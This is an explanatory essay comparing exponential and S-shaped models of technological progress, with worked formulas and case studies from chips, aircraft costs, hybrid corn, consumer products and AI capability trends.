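# Exponential or S-shaped: the pattern of technological progress, with GPS and AI as test cases

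## The curves and what they measure

Technology forecasters extend past measurements into the future, but they disagree about which curve to use. Some expect exponential growth, in which progress increases by the same percentage every year. Others expect an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. AI has made the dispute more important, and satellite navigation has become one of its test cases. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks cited the slow acceptance of the Global Positioning System (GPS) to argue that AI would arrive later than enthusiasts expected.

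The choice of curve matters because two curves can be almost indistinguishable today and far apart in ten years. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and used those times to work out the length of task that each AI model completes half the time, which they call its time horizon. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they calculated that if the trend held for real software work, AI could automate many month-long tasks within five years. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*,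 the next model to appear broke away from their curve. Even so, someone choosing a degree or drafting a law in February 2026 would have prepared for a very different 2030 depending on which curve they trusted.

### The two formulas

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard formula for exponential growth:

A(t) = A0 × exp(kt)

Here A(t) is the quantity at time t, A0 is its starting value and k is the growth rate. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The doubling time is constant and equals 0.693 divided by k. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line.

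The logistic curve is the standard symmetrical S-curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published it in 1838 as a model of population growth:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

N(t) is again the quantity at time t, and K is the ceiling. The inflection point, where the curve is steepest, is at time t0. The exponential term equals 1 there, so N is half of K. The growth rate would be r if there were no ceiling. Long before t0, the exponential term is so much larger than the 1 beside it that N is approximately K × exp(r(t - t0)), which is ordinary exponential growth. Long after t0, the term shrinks towards zero and N approaches K.

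Ord gets the same curve by starting with exponential growth, where the rate of change is kA, and subtracting a braking term, kA²/K. This term is negligible while A is small and cancels the growth when A reaches its ceiling, K. The percentage growth rate is k(1 - A/K), so a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling grows at 90% of its original percentage rate, and one at nine-tenths grows at 10% of it.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing held it back, so k and r are both 0.693. The table compares unlimited growth with logistic growth towards a ceiling of 100. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point at about 6.6 years.

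| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 93% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 76% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 44% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 9% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 98.8 | 1% |

In year 3 the exponential value is about 7% higher than the logistic one. Ten years later it is 83 times higher.

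In this example, how far the logistic falls below the exponential depends on the height of the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 100 to one million brings the logistic value in year 13 to about 8,125, less than 1% below the exponential. So knowing that a technology follows an S-curve helps very little with prediction without a rough estimate of the ceiling. Forecasters who disagree about the shape of progress mostly disagree about how high the ceiling is. Astral Codex Ten grants that every exponential eventually flattens, since no process can grow forever, and objects only to the habit of assuming that the flattening is about to start. Ord likewise treats an exponential as a good model of the start of a process that later meets some limit.

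People can also agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether growth has slowed. The logistic quantity's percentage growth falls from the first year, but the amount it adds each year rises until year 7, when it peaks at about 17, then drops to about 7 in year 10. The total rises throughout. Similarly, a company that sells one durable machine to each customer may see its sales fall while the number of machines in use is still rising. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) warns against treating cumulative totals, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable, and argues that misuse of S-curves usually comes from such misreadings rather than from the curve itself.

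Some S-curves are asymmetrical. The Gompertz curve is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling and then flattens more gradually than a logistic curve. A forecaster who assumes symmetry and estimates the ceiling by doubling the level at the steepest point will therefore guess about a quarter too low.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter because the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains this in discussing AI systems that help build better AI systems. Some superexponential formulas reach infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects something to stop any real process before then.

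### Performance, cost, uptake and effect

The formulas work for any quantity, and arguments about progress often go wrong because the two sides mean different quantities. Performance is how well a technology does its job, such as the error in metres of a position fix. Cost is what people pay for it, such as the price of a navigation receiver. Uptake is how many people, firms or devices use it. The landline telephone took 60 years to reach 80% adoption and colour television took 15, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Effect is the difference the technology makes to output, income or daily life, such as the hours drivers save by not getting lost.

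These quantities influence one another, but they need not move together. A receiver whose accuracy stopped improving years ago can still gain new users as its price falls, and a technology can improve quickly for years while few people use it. If one of the four has levelled off, or has taken decades to rise, that is therefore only weak evidence about the other three until someone explains the connection.

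Uptake has several meanings. The article in Communications of the ACM separates adoption, in which people commit to a technology in their everyday practices, from diffusion, in which information about it spreads and gives them the chance to adopt. Many economists use "diffusion" for both. A count of adopters also leaves out how much each of them uses the technology, so someone who flies once a decade counts the same as someone who flies every week. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, argue that the productivity gain from a transport technology depends on how often people use it, not on whether they use it at all. They therefore prefer measures such as card payments per person to the share of people who own a card. Such measures are closer to effect but still don't capture it, since a card payment may save its user a lot of trouble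 or hardly any.

### How the scale can settle the shape

Some scales have a maximum, such as a test score or the share of households that own a telephone, neither of which can pass 100%. Growth on these scales must flatten eventually, whatever happens to the technology. A measure in hours of work or dollars of spending has no built-in limit, so it can keep growing for as long as the technology and the money allow. A forecaster's choice of scale can therefore determine in advance whether the curve is S-shaped or exponential.

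The method of Kwa and colleagues connects the two kinds of scale with a formula. A model's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between the logarithm of its time horizon and the logarithm of the task's length. In the simplest version, the chance equals h / (h + L), where h is the time horizon and L is the length of the task. Suppose a test consists entirely of one-hour tasks, and the time horizon of successive models starts at seven and a half minutes and doubles every year. Their scores in successive years are 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. These scores follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point in the year when the time horizon reaches one hour. The yearly gains eventually shrink, so someone who followed only the scores might conclude that AI progress was slowing, even though the time horizon of the same models was still doubling every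 year.

This is a large part of why METR, the research organisation behind the study, chose to measure in hours. Kwa and colleagues observed that models were reaching the top of individual tests faster and faster, which left no common scale for comparing early models with recent ones. On METR's scale, GPT-2 (2019) had a time horizon of two seconds and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Ge and colleagues doubt that the growth is exponential, but they agree that a score with an upper limit cannot settle the question.

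A scale with no upper limit can also distort the picture of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Difficulty stayed almost the same between about two and thirty minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks therefore takes much less improvement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on a logarithmic plot of time horizons can therefore include some stretches that take little improvement and others that take much more.

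That finding is a reason to be wary of treating task length in hours as a measure of general capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a seven-month doubling to mean that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and extrapolates to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Task length does more than triple each year at that rate, but capability grows by the same factor only if it is proportional to task length, and the measurements don't establish that.

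The same problem arises more simply with cost. If the price of a job starts at $100 and halves every year, it falls by $50 in the first year, $25 in the second and about $3 in the fifth. On an ordinary graph, the price seems to be levelling off just above zero. But if the graph shows how many jobs $100 will buy, the line runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, with no sign of slowing.

Comin and colleagues tested how much the scale matters for uptake. They assembled records of about 115 technologies in over 150 countries across two centuries, measured by amount of use wherever possible. They then tried to fit a logistic curve to each of 5,700 technology-country pairs. The share of farmland under modern crop varieties, which cannot pass 100%, followed an S-curve quite well, but kilometres flown per person did not. Overall, they judged the logistic curve a poor description in 3,507 cases, about three in five.

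That total needs some discounting. In 1,171 of the cases, they ruled out the logistic curve because they judged that the measure, such as electricity or cars per person, clearly had no fixed ceiling. In roughly 1,300 more, the data curved too little for the fitting procedure to work, as data from a short stretch of a long S-curve also would. Even so, the S-curves that economists had found since the 1950s came largely from measuring the share of potential users who had adopted a technology, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

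Growth on an open-ended scale can still stop. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour for decades, though the scale has no upper limit. A plateau on such a scale at least reflects something about the technology or what people will pay for, not just the choice of measure.

### Slow at first, then fast

Exponential curves and S-curves both start slowly and then rise rapidly, although people often treat this pattern as the mark of one or the other. Only the S-curve then levels off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), which draws on 120 mature technologies from canals to mobile phones, describes the S-curve of uptake as slow, then rapid, then level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes exponential growth as seeming slow at first and explosive later, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before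 it.

Astral Codex Ten's plain example of an S-curve is an epidemic, which shows why the early stages of exponential and S-shaped growth match. Each patient infects others, and cases multiply as long as nearly everyone a patient meets is still healthy. Growth slows only when the infection starts to run out of people to infect. A doctor who counts cases in the first weeks sees steady multiplication and learns almost nothing from the count about how many people the disease will eventually reach. Uptake of a new product can follow the same pattern when customers copy their neighbours.

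Exponential growth also has no moment of take-off, although graphs seem to show one. On an ordinary scale, a graph of the table's exponential column up to year 10 stays near the bottom until about year 7 and then rises steeply. If the graph continues to year 20, when the value passes one million, year 10 falls in the flat part and the bend seems to come around year 17. The apparent bend is always near the right-hand edge, wherever the graph stops.

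A slow start is therefore not evidence that a ceiling is near, nor is a sudden acceleration evidence against a ceiling. In the worked example, the logistic value is still within 7% of the exponential in year 3 and doesn't fall a quarter below it until about year 5, when it is nearly a quarter of the way to its ceiling. Real measurements scatter around any curve, so a forecaster would usually have to wait longer to see the difference.

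## The case for exponential progress

Early measurements rarely show whether growth will level off, so people who expect exponential progress point to technologies that kept improving exponentially for decades and to reasons why progress might produce more progress. When they have no good explanation for a trend, some argue that it will continue just because it has lasted so long.

### Moore's law

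The most famous record of exponential progress is that of the computer chip. Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon. The cost per component was lowest when each circuit held a certain number of components. With fewer, the manufacturer spent too much on silicon and packaging per component, and with more, too many circuits came out defective. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put this number at 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

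Moore extrapolated this thousandfold increase from a handful of points that went back only to 1959. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he had not expected much precision, yet new chips stayed close to his line for the whole decade. In 1975 he worked out where the growth had come from. Larger chips and smaller components accounted for a little over half of it. The rest came from what he called cleverness, such as squeezing out wasted space, and the latest memory chips had no wasted space left. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two. He expected this to happen after five more years at the old pace, because Intel, his new company, had a promising type of memory on the way, but that memory failed and the slowdown came immediately.

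The chip industry's growth remained exponential but slowed from a rate of about 1,000-fold to 32-fold per decade.

People have since extended the term "Moore's law" to other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses it for any technology whose cost falls exponentially, whatever the rate. In this general form, cost depends on time rather than on how much is produced.

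### Wright's law

An older rule links cost to production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of successive aeroplanes of the same model. Cost fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number built so far, doubled:

C(n) = C1 × n^(-b)

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, C1 is the cost of the first, and b determines how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), so a 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.322. This case was familiar to aircraft makers, and *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND study, calls it the "Eighty Per Cent Curve".

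Suppose the first machine off a production line costs $100,000, and the cost per machine falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The second machine then costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000, the eighth $51,200 and the 1,024th about $10,700. The first doubling takes one more machine and the tenth takes 512, so how fast costs fall depends on how fast production grows. The next table compares two factories, one that doubles its cumulative production every year and one that builds 100 machines a year. By the end of year 1, each has built 100 machines, and a machine costs $1,000.

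| Year | Growing factory: total built | Growing factory: cost | Steady factory: total built | Steady factory: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | $800 | 200 | $800 |
| 4 | 800 | $512 | 400 | $640 |
| 8 | 12,800 | $210 | 800 | $512 |
| 11 | 102,400 | $107 | 1,100 | $462 |

At the growing factory, costs fall by 20% a year, just as they would under Moore's law. If cumulative production n grows exponentially at rate g, it is proportional to exp(gt), and Wright's formula makes cost proportional to exp(-bgt), an exponential decline at rate b × g. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) credit an earlier researcher, Sahal, with noticing this. In their data on 62 technologies, production had nearly always grown roughly exponentially, so both laws usually fit past costs about equally well.

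If Moore's law holds, a government that wants cheap solar panels can wait for them, whereas if Wright's law holds, it can get them sooner by buying more now. Under Wright's law, progress also stays exponential only while production grows exponentially. Once a market stops growing, costs fall slowly, as they do at a factory with steady output.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give two reasons to doubt that production drives the fall in cost. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling prices may be increasing production rather than the reverse. They also cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially.

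### Learning, scale and money

Part of Wright's explanation was that people learn by doing. Workers became more proficient and faced fewer disruptive changes. Longer production runs also spread the time spent setting up machines over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled workers do the job.

Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. Direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. A standard Wright's law fit gives a 27.9% fall per doubling of cumulative production. But Boeing then cut production to make way for a newer bomber, and by December direct labour had risen to 21,357 hours per airframe. Cumulative production was still rising, so Wright's law would have predicted a further fall. Some of the earlier gain had probably come from building hundreds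 of aircraft a month rather than from accumulated experience. Mishina notes that most data cannot separate the two effects, because total output and the rate of output usually rise together.

Growing markets can also sustain progress by providing money for more research and better factories. In *No exponential is forever*, Moore (2003) attributed the chip industry's growth to a unique technology and an "extremely elastic market", in which buyers bought far more when prices fell. The industry's revenue grew about a hundredfold between 1968 and 2004.

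That spending matters because progress often gets harder. Suppose each doubling of performance costs twice as much as the one before. On a fixed research budget, each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, but a budget that doubles every two years can fund one every two years. Progress can therefore stay exponential despite rising difficulty, as long as spending also grows exponentially. By 2006 Moore was worried about this because the cost of chip-making equipment was rising faster than the industry's revenue.

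Chip makers also turned the trend into a target. When they recognised that a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived every three years, they began introducing one every two years to get ahead of competitors. This shared target helps explain why progress was so regular, though it cannot remove a physical limit.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious case for exponential progress. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology resembles biological evolution, in that each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, for example. His model of this loop has two equations:

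V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

V is the computing power a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C1 and C2 are constants. In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and in the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to how much there already is, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then added exponentially growing spending on computers to the model, which makes the growth superexponential.

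The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries get harder, the loop weakens, and progress may be slower than exponential unless spending rises enough to compensate.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over as the old one reaches its limits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth, so a limit on one kind of chip would not refute his law.

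This is strong evidence about computing, although Kurzweil chose famous machines rather than a random sample. It measures performance per dollar and does not show that adoption or impact grew at the same rate.

Kurzweil's evidence for technology as a whole is much weaker. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. But there is no agreed unit for measuring overall progress, and anyone listing milestones is likely to remember more of the recent ones.

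*Technology over the long run* (Roser, 2023) makes the more modest claim that technological change has become far faster. About 2.4 million years passed between the first stone tools and the control of fire, but only 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing. Roser adds that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so AI could speed it up further. If so, AI would be a much more general version of Kurzweil's loop, since it could help with research in any field, not only computer design.

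### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that when nobody understands a trend well enough to model it, the default should be Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it has already lasted. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect an eruption soon if the sign shows ten minutes, but should not wait for one if it shows 100,000 years.

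Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, making it seven years old in 2026, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two more years. The figure follows if 2026 is a random moment in the trend's life, so that the fraction already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends before it is nine years old only if its first seven years are more than 7/9 of its life, which has a probability of 1 - 7/9, or 22%.

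More generally, a trend of age t0 has a t0/t chance of reaching age t. The AI trend has an even chance of lasting until 2033 and a one-in-three chance of lasting until 2040. Moore's trend was about six years old in 1965, so by this rule it had a 6/16 chance, or 38%, of lasting another ten years, as Moore predicted.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, reaches approximately the same formula with a different argument. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, so a forecaster should expect older trends to last longer, even though age itself doesn't make them more durable.

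The answer depends heavily on the starting year. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative, and other years are also defensible.

| Start of the trend | Reason for choosing it | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Neural networks' breakthrough in image recognition | 13% | 2040 |
| 2017 | Alexander's alternative | 18% | 2035 |
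| 2019 | Alexander's choice | 22% | 2033 |
| 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | 33% | 2030 |
| 2024 | First reasoning models | 50% | 2028 |

The estimate also depends on whether "average" means the median or the mean. Alexander says that a process continues "on average" for as long as it has already lasted, and he gets 22% by treating that as the median. Ord shows that the median and mean remaining lifetimes cannot both equal the trend's current age, t0. If the mean does, the chance of reaching age t is (t0/t)², and the chance that the AI trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

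A deeper problem is that the random-moment argument assumes ignorance. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He later checked it on 313 world leaders, and about 95% of them left office within the range to which his rule gave a 95% chance. But that range runs from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times that time. For the AI trend, it would be about another two months to 273 years.

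In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) objects that Gott's rule works for a group of mixed ages but can fail badly for an individual whose age is known. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. The rule gave each of them an even chance of living to twice its age, and Caves bet that none would. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Caves thinks the rule is suitable only when nothing suggests how long the process will probably last, so it should not be used for dogs by anyone who knows how long they live.

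Forecasters do have such information about AI. They can estimate how long companies can keep increasing their spending and building data centres. Alexander agrees that understanding a trend is better than relying on its age, and offers Lindy's law as a default for people who distrust the detailed models. He asks anyone who confidently expects AI progress to stop soon for a better model or a reason why the default does not apply. That is reasonable, but Lindy's law gives only modest support to long extrapolations. It also does not predict what follows when a trend ends. Moore's annual doubling, for example, gave way to a slower exponential rather than a plateau.

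### When the growth will end

Moore accepted the usual objection to exponential progress. "No exponential is forever," he told chip engineers in 2003, according to eWEEK. "Your job is to delay forever." *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reports that in the same talk he called another decade "probably straightforward". Asked three years later when the trend would end, he said "Not very soon", but added that he could see only a decade or so ahead.

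Kurzweil answered the objection by contrasting technology with rabbits in a new habitat. The rabbits multiply until they run out of food and space, whereas technology draws on human ingenuity and on tools that keep improving. He accepted that matter and energy limit computing, but expected those limits to become important only after the twenty-first century.

For most decisions, when exponential growth will end matters more than the certainty that it will. A limit reached in 2100 makes little difference to someone planning for 2035. Forecasters can also predict the end too early. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of solar power, which kept growing at the same rate while official forecasts repeatedly showed its growth levelling off.

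Exponential forecasts can fail just as badly. In 1975 Moore also extrapolated the size of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and his trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. Several years after 2000, the industry was using wafers about 12 inches across.

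## The case for S-shaped progress

People who expect S-curves think that predictions like Moore's forecast of 57-inch wafers fail for ordinary reasons, which a forecaster can sometimes spot in advance. Their best evidence concerns adoption, where the number of possible users sets an upper limit.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older varieties. It left the experimental stage in about 1927. The sociologists Ryan and Gross report in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that almost every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. Yet some farmers had started ten years before others.

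To find out why, Gross interviewed farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. The first results, published in 1943, covered 259 farmers. Gridium's *Hybrid seeds & energy harvesting*, which summarises a later account by the sociologist Everett Rogers, puts the whole adoption process at 13 years. Planting took five to eight years to take off, and adoption followed an S-shaped curve. Conversations between farmers played a major part.

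Those conversations do not explain why Iowa switched so much earlier than Alabama. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to different parts of the United States and compared their starting dates, speeds and ceilings. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained the differences mainly by profit:

- **Starting date.** Breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and they began where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their corn acreage in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not until after 1948. Southern farmers had little choice, because good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s.
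- **Speed.** The percentage gain in yield was similar everywhere, so farmers on productive land gained more. An extra 15% is 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. A large gain is also easier to notice in a trial, and almost every farmer tried the seed on a small area first.
- **Ceiling.** By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, they had levelled off at about 30 to 60%, because they did not pay on poor land without irrigation.

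Someone who knew the yields in western Kansas could therefore have predicted that uptake would stop well short of 100%. Griliches warned that a ceiling can move, for instance when breeders produce better hybrids.

*Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* disputes part of this explanation. It argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936, and attributes early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. Wallace, who ran the department, had founded the most prominent hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Adoption followed an S-curve either way, but if the paper is right, profit alone would not have predicted when it began.

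### Why imitation produces an S-curve

Frank Bass put imitation into a formula in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In a slightly simplified notation, it is:

New buyers this year = (p + q × N/M) × (M - N)

M is the number of people who will eventually buy the product, and N is the number who already have. The first bracket is the chance that a remaining customer buys this year. Part of that chance, p, is constant, and the rest grows with the share of customers who already own the product. The second bracket is the number of customers left.

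Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, use the example of a room temperature control unit with 16 million potential buyers, p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. The formula then gives these figures:

| Year | Chance that a remaining customer buys | New buyers (millions) | Total buyers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 38% | 1.9 | 12.9 |
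| 8 | 46% | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.2 | 15.8 |

The remaining customers become more likely to buy each year, but sales fall after year 4 because few of them are left. If p is almost zero, growth is close to a logistic curve. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch and then decline, as with blockbuster films, so uptake has no slow start.

Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. Using it for a new product is harder, because it takes several periods of sales data to estimate the curve reliably, and by then a company has already made its main investments. Lilien and colleagues therefore recommend estimating M separately, for example with a survey of buying intentions. Forecasters also tend to borrow p and q from products that succeeded, which makes any new product look promising.

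### When a new product replaces an old one

J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry studied products that compete to meet the same need, such as detergent and soap. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, gives their formula, which can be written as:

f / (1 - f) = exp(c(t - th))

Here f is the new product's market share, th is the time when f reaches 50%, and c sets the speed of growth. The share follows a logistic curve, but the ratio of the new product's share to the old one's grows exponentially. Fisher and Pry called the time from 10% to 90% the takeover time. If the takeover time is 20 years, the ratio grows by about 25% a year, and a product with 1% of the market is about 21 years from reaching half.

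They fitted the model to 17 substitutions. Synthetic rubber had a takeover time of 58 years, while a new type of steel furnace took 10.5 years. The fits were remarkably good, but the list also included plastic replacing metal in cars, which was supposed to be half complete by 1981. Cars are still mostly metal. The model assumes that a product that has won a few percent of a market will go on to win nearly all of it, but plastic turned out to suit only some parts of a car.

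### Diminishing returns to research

Running out of customers can't explain why performance follows an S-curve. The business writer Richard Foster offered another explanation in a book quoted in Farnam Street's *Innovation*. He plotted a product's improvement against the effort spent on it. Early research achieves little because engineers lack some essential knowledge. Once they have it, progress is rapid until they approach a limit, where each further gain takes more effort than the last. "Ships don't sail much faster," Foster wrote, "cash registers don't work much better".

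Foster thought it was a mistake to plot progress against time, because such a graph doesn't show how fast spending is rising. A technology that seems to be improving steadily may therefore be close to its limit.

Customers may also start to want something else. By the 1950s detergents were getting clothes about as clean as possible, so detergent makers competed on brightness instead. Frayed fibres made even clean clothes look grey. Procter & Gamble added chemicals that reflect light, and customers thought their clothes were cleaner.

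Limits are easy to misjudge. In 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make long-distance flight practical.

### Modis against Kurzweil

Kurzweil expects exponential progress to lead to a "Singularity", a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s. Long before him, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes. Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, as Ord notes, but thought the limits were far off.

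The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the limits to growth are close. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that all natural growth follows S-curves because it eventually runs out of room. When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it. Modis considered this the point where people can no longer confuse the two, and it leaves room for about a sevenfold increase. He also argued that growth has no serious impact on society until it is somewhere near a tenth of its ceiling. If so, any trend already transforming society has at most about a 14-fold increase left, far too little for a Singularity.

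The second step is the weak one, because a technology can have a large impact at a hundredth of its eventual level if the ceiling is high enough. Modis supported this step with a comparison to tree seedlings, which are vulnerable while small, and with three examples whose ceilings he had estimated by fitting curves.

Several of his ceilings were too low:

- **Internet use.** Modis thought that it had peaked at 72% of the US population and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. About nine in ten people in both places now use the internet.
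- **Computer chips.** He expected less than an eightfold further increase in the number of transistors on a processor. Intel's largest had about 3 billion in 2012, which implies a ceiling below 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor released in 2021, has 57 billion.
- **US oil.** Modis's curve for total US oil production implied that annual output would keep falling. Shale drilling reversed the decline, and output passed its 1970 record in 2018.

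Modis also applied the S-curve to history as a whole, using milestones such as the printing press and the internet. He treated the main milestones as equally important and assumed that the sooner the next one followed, the more change a milestone had brought. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none of them. His logistic S-curve put the next one in about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years ahead of that forecast, and expected the next in about 2050.

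This is weak evidence for either curve. Modis acknowledges that milestones before the Renaissance fit a pure exponential, so the case for a slowdown rests on a few recent events. Counting the smartphone or the first successes of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as milestones could remove the gap Modis found.

### Brooks and the iPod

Rodney Brooks made a narrower argument in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the same essay in which he discussed GPS. He accused many people of "exponentialism", by which he meant expecting an exponential to continue just because it has so far. He had done something similar himself. When he ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, he showed sponsors how much music storage an iPod costing $400 or less had offered:

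| Year | Storage (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 |
| 2004 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |

He would then extrapolate a few years ahead and ask what people would do with so much memory in their pockets. The trend implied a $400 iPod with 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400.

The 160,000 figure assumes that storage doubled every year, but the table shows four doublings in five years. At that rate, the 2017 forecast would be about 41,000 gigabytes, which is still 160 times too high.

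Brooks concluded that reaching a physical limit is one of two ways an exponential can end, and he thought silicon chips were reaching theirs. Chip makers could keep shrinking components because a circuit only has to register whether a charge is present, and a smaller charge works as well. But eventually a component holds so few electrons that quantum effects disrupt it.

Growth can also stop because nobody has an economic reason to continue it. Brooks thought this had happened to the iPod, since few buyers would pay for more storage once it could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. Engineers could still increase storage, and by 2021 Apple was selling an iPhone with about 1,000 gigabytes. Growth that stops for lack of demand can resume when people find new uses, whereas getting past a physical limit usually requires a different technology.

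Brooks applied the same reasoning to AI. Deep learning had taken 30 years to succeed, and he called its success "an isolated event". He expected more such events but saw no law that determined how often they would occur.

### What could slow AI down

AI developers improve their models by using more computing power, which requires chips, electricity, data and money, and by finding better methods, which requires new ideas. A shortage of any of these could slow progress.

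Spending cannot keep growing very fast for long. If a company spent $10 billion on a new model in 2026 and tripled that amount every year, it would have to spend $197 trillion in 2035, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Investors would refuse to fund this long before then, unless revenue grew almost as fast. If they refused, the growth would end for economic reasons, which is one of the kinds of ending Brooks describes.

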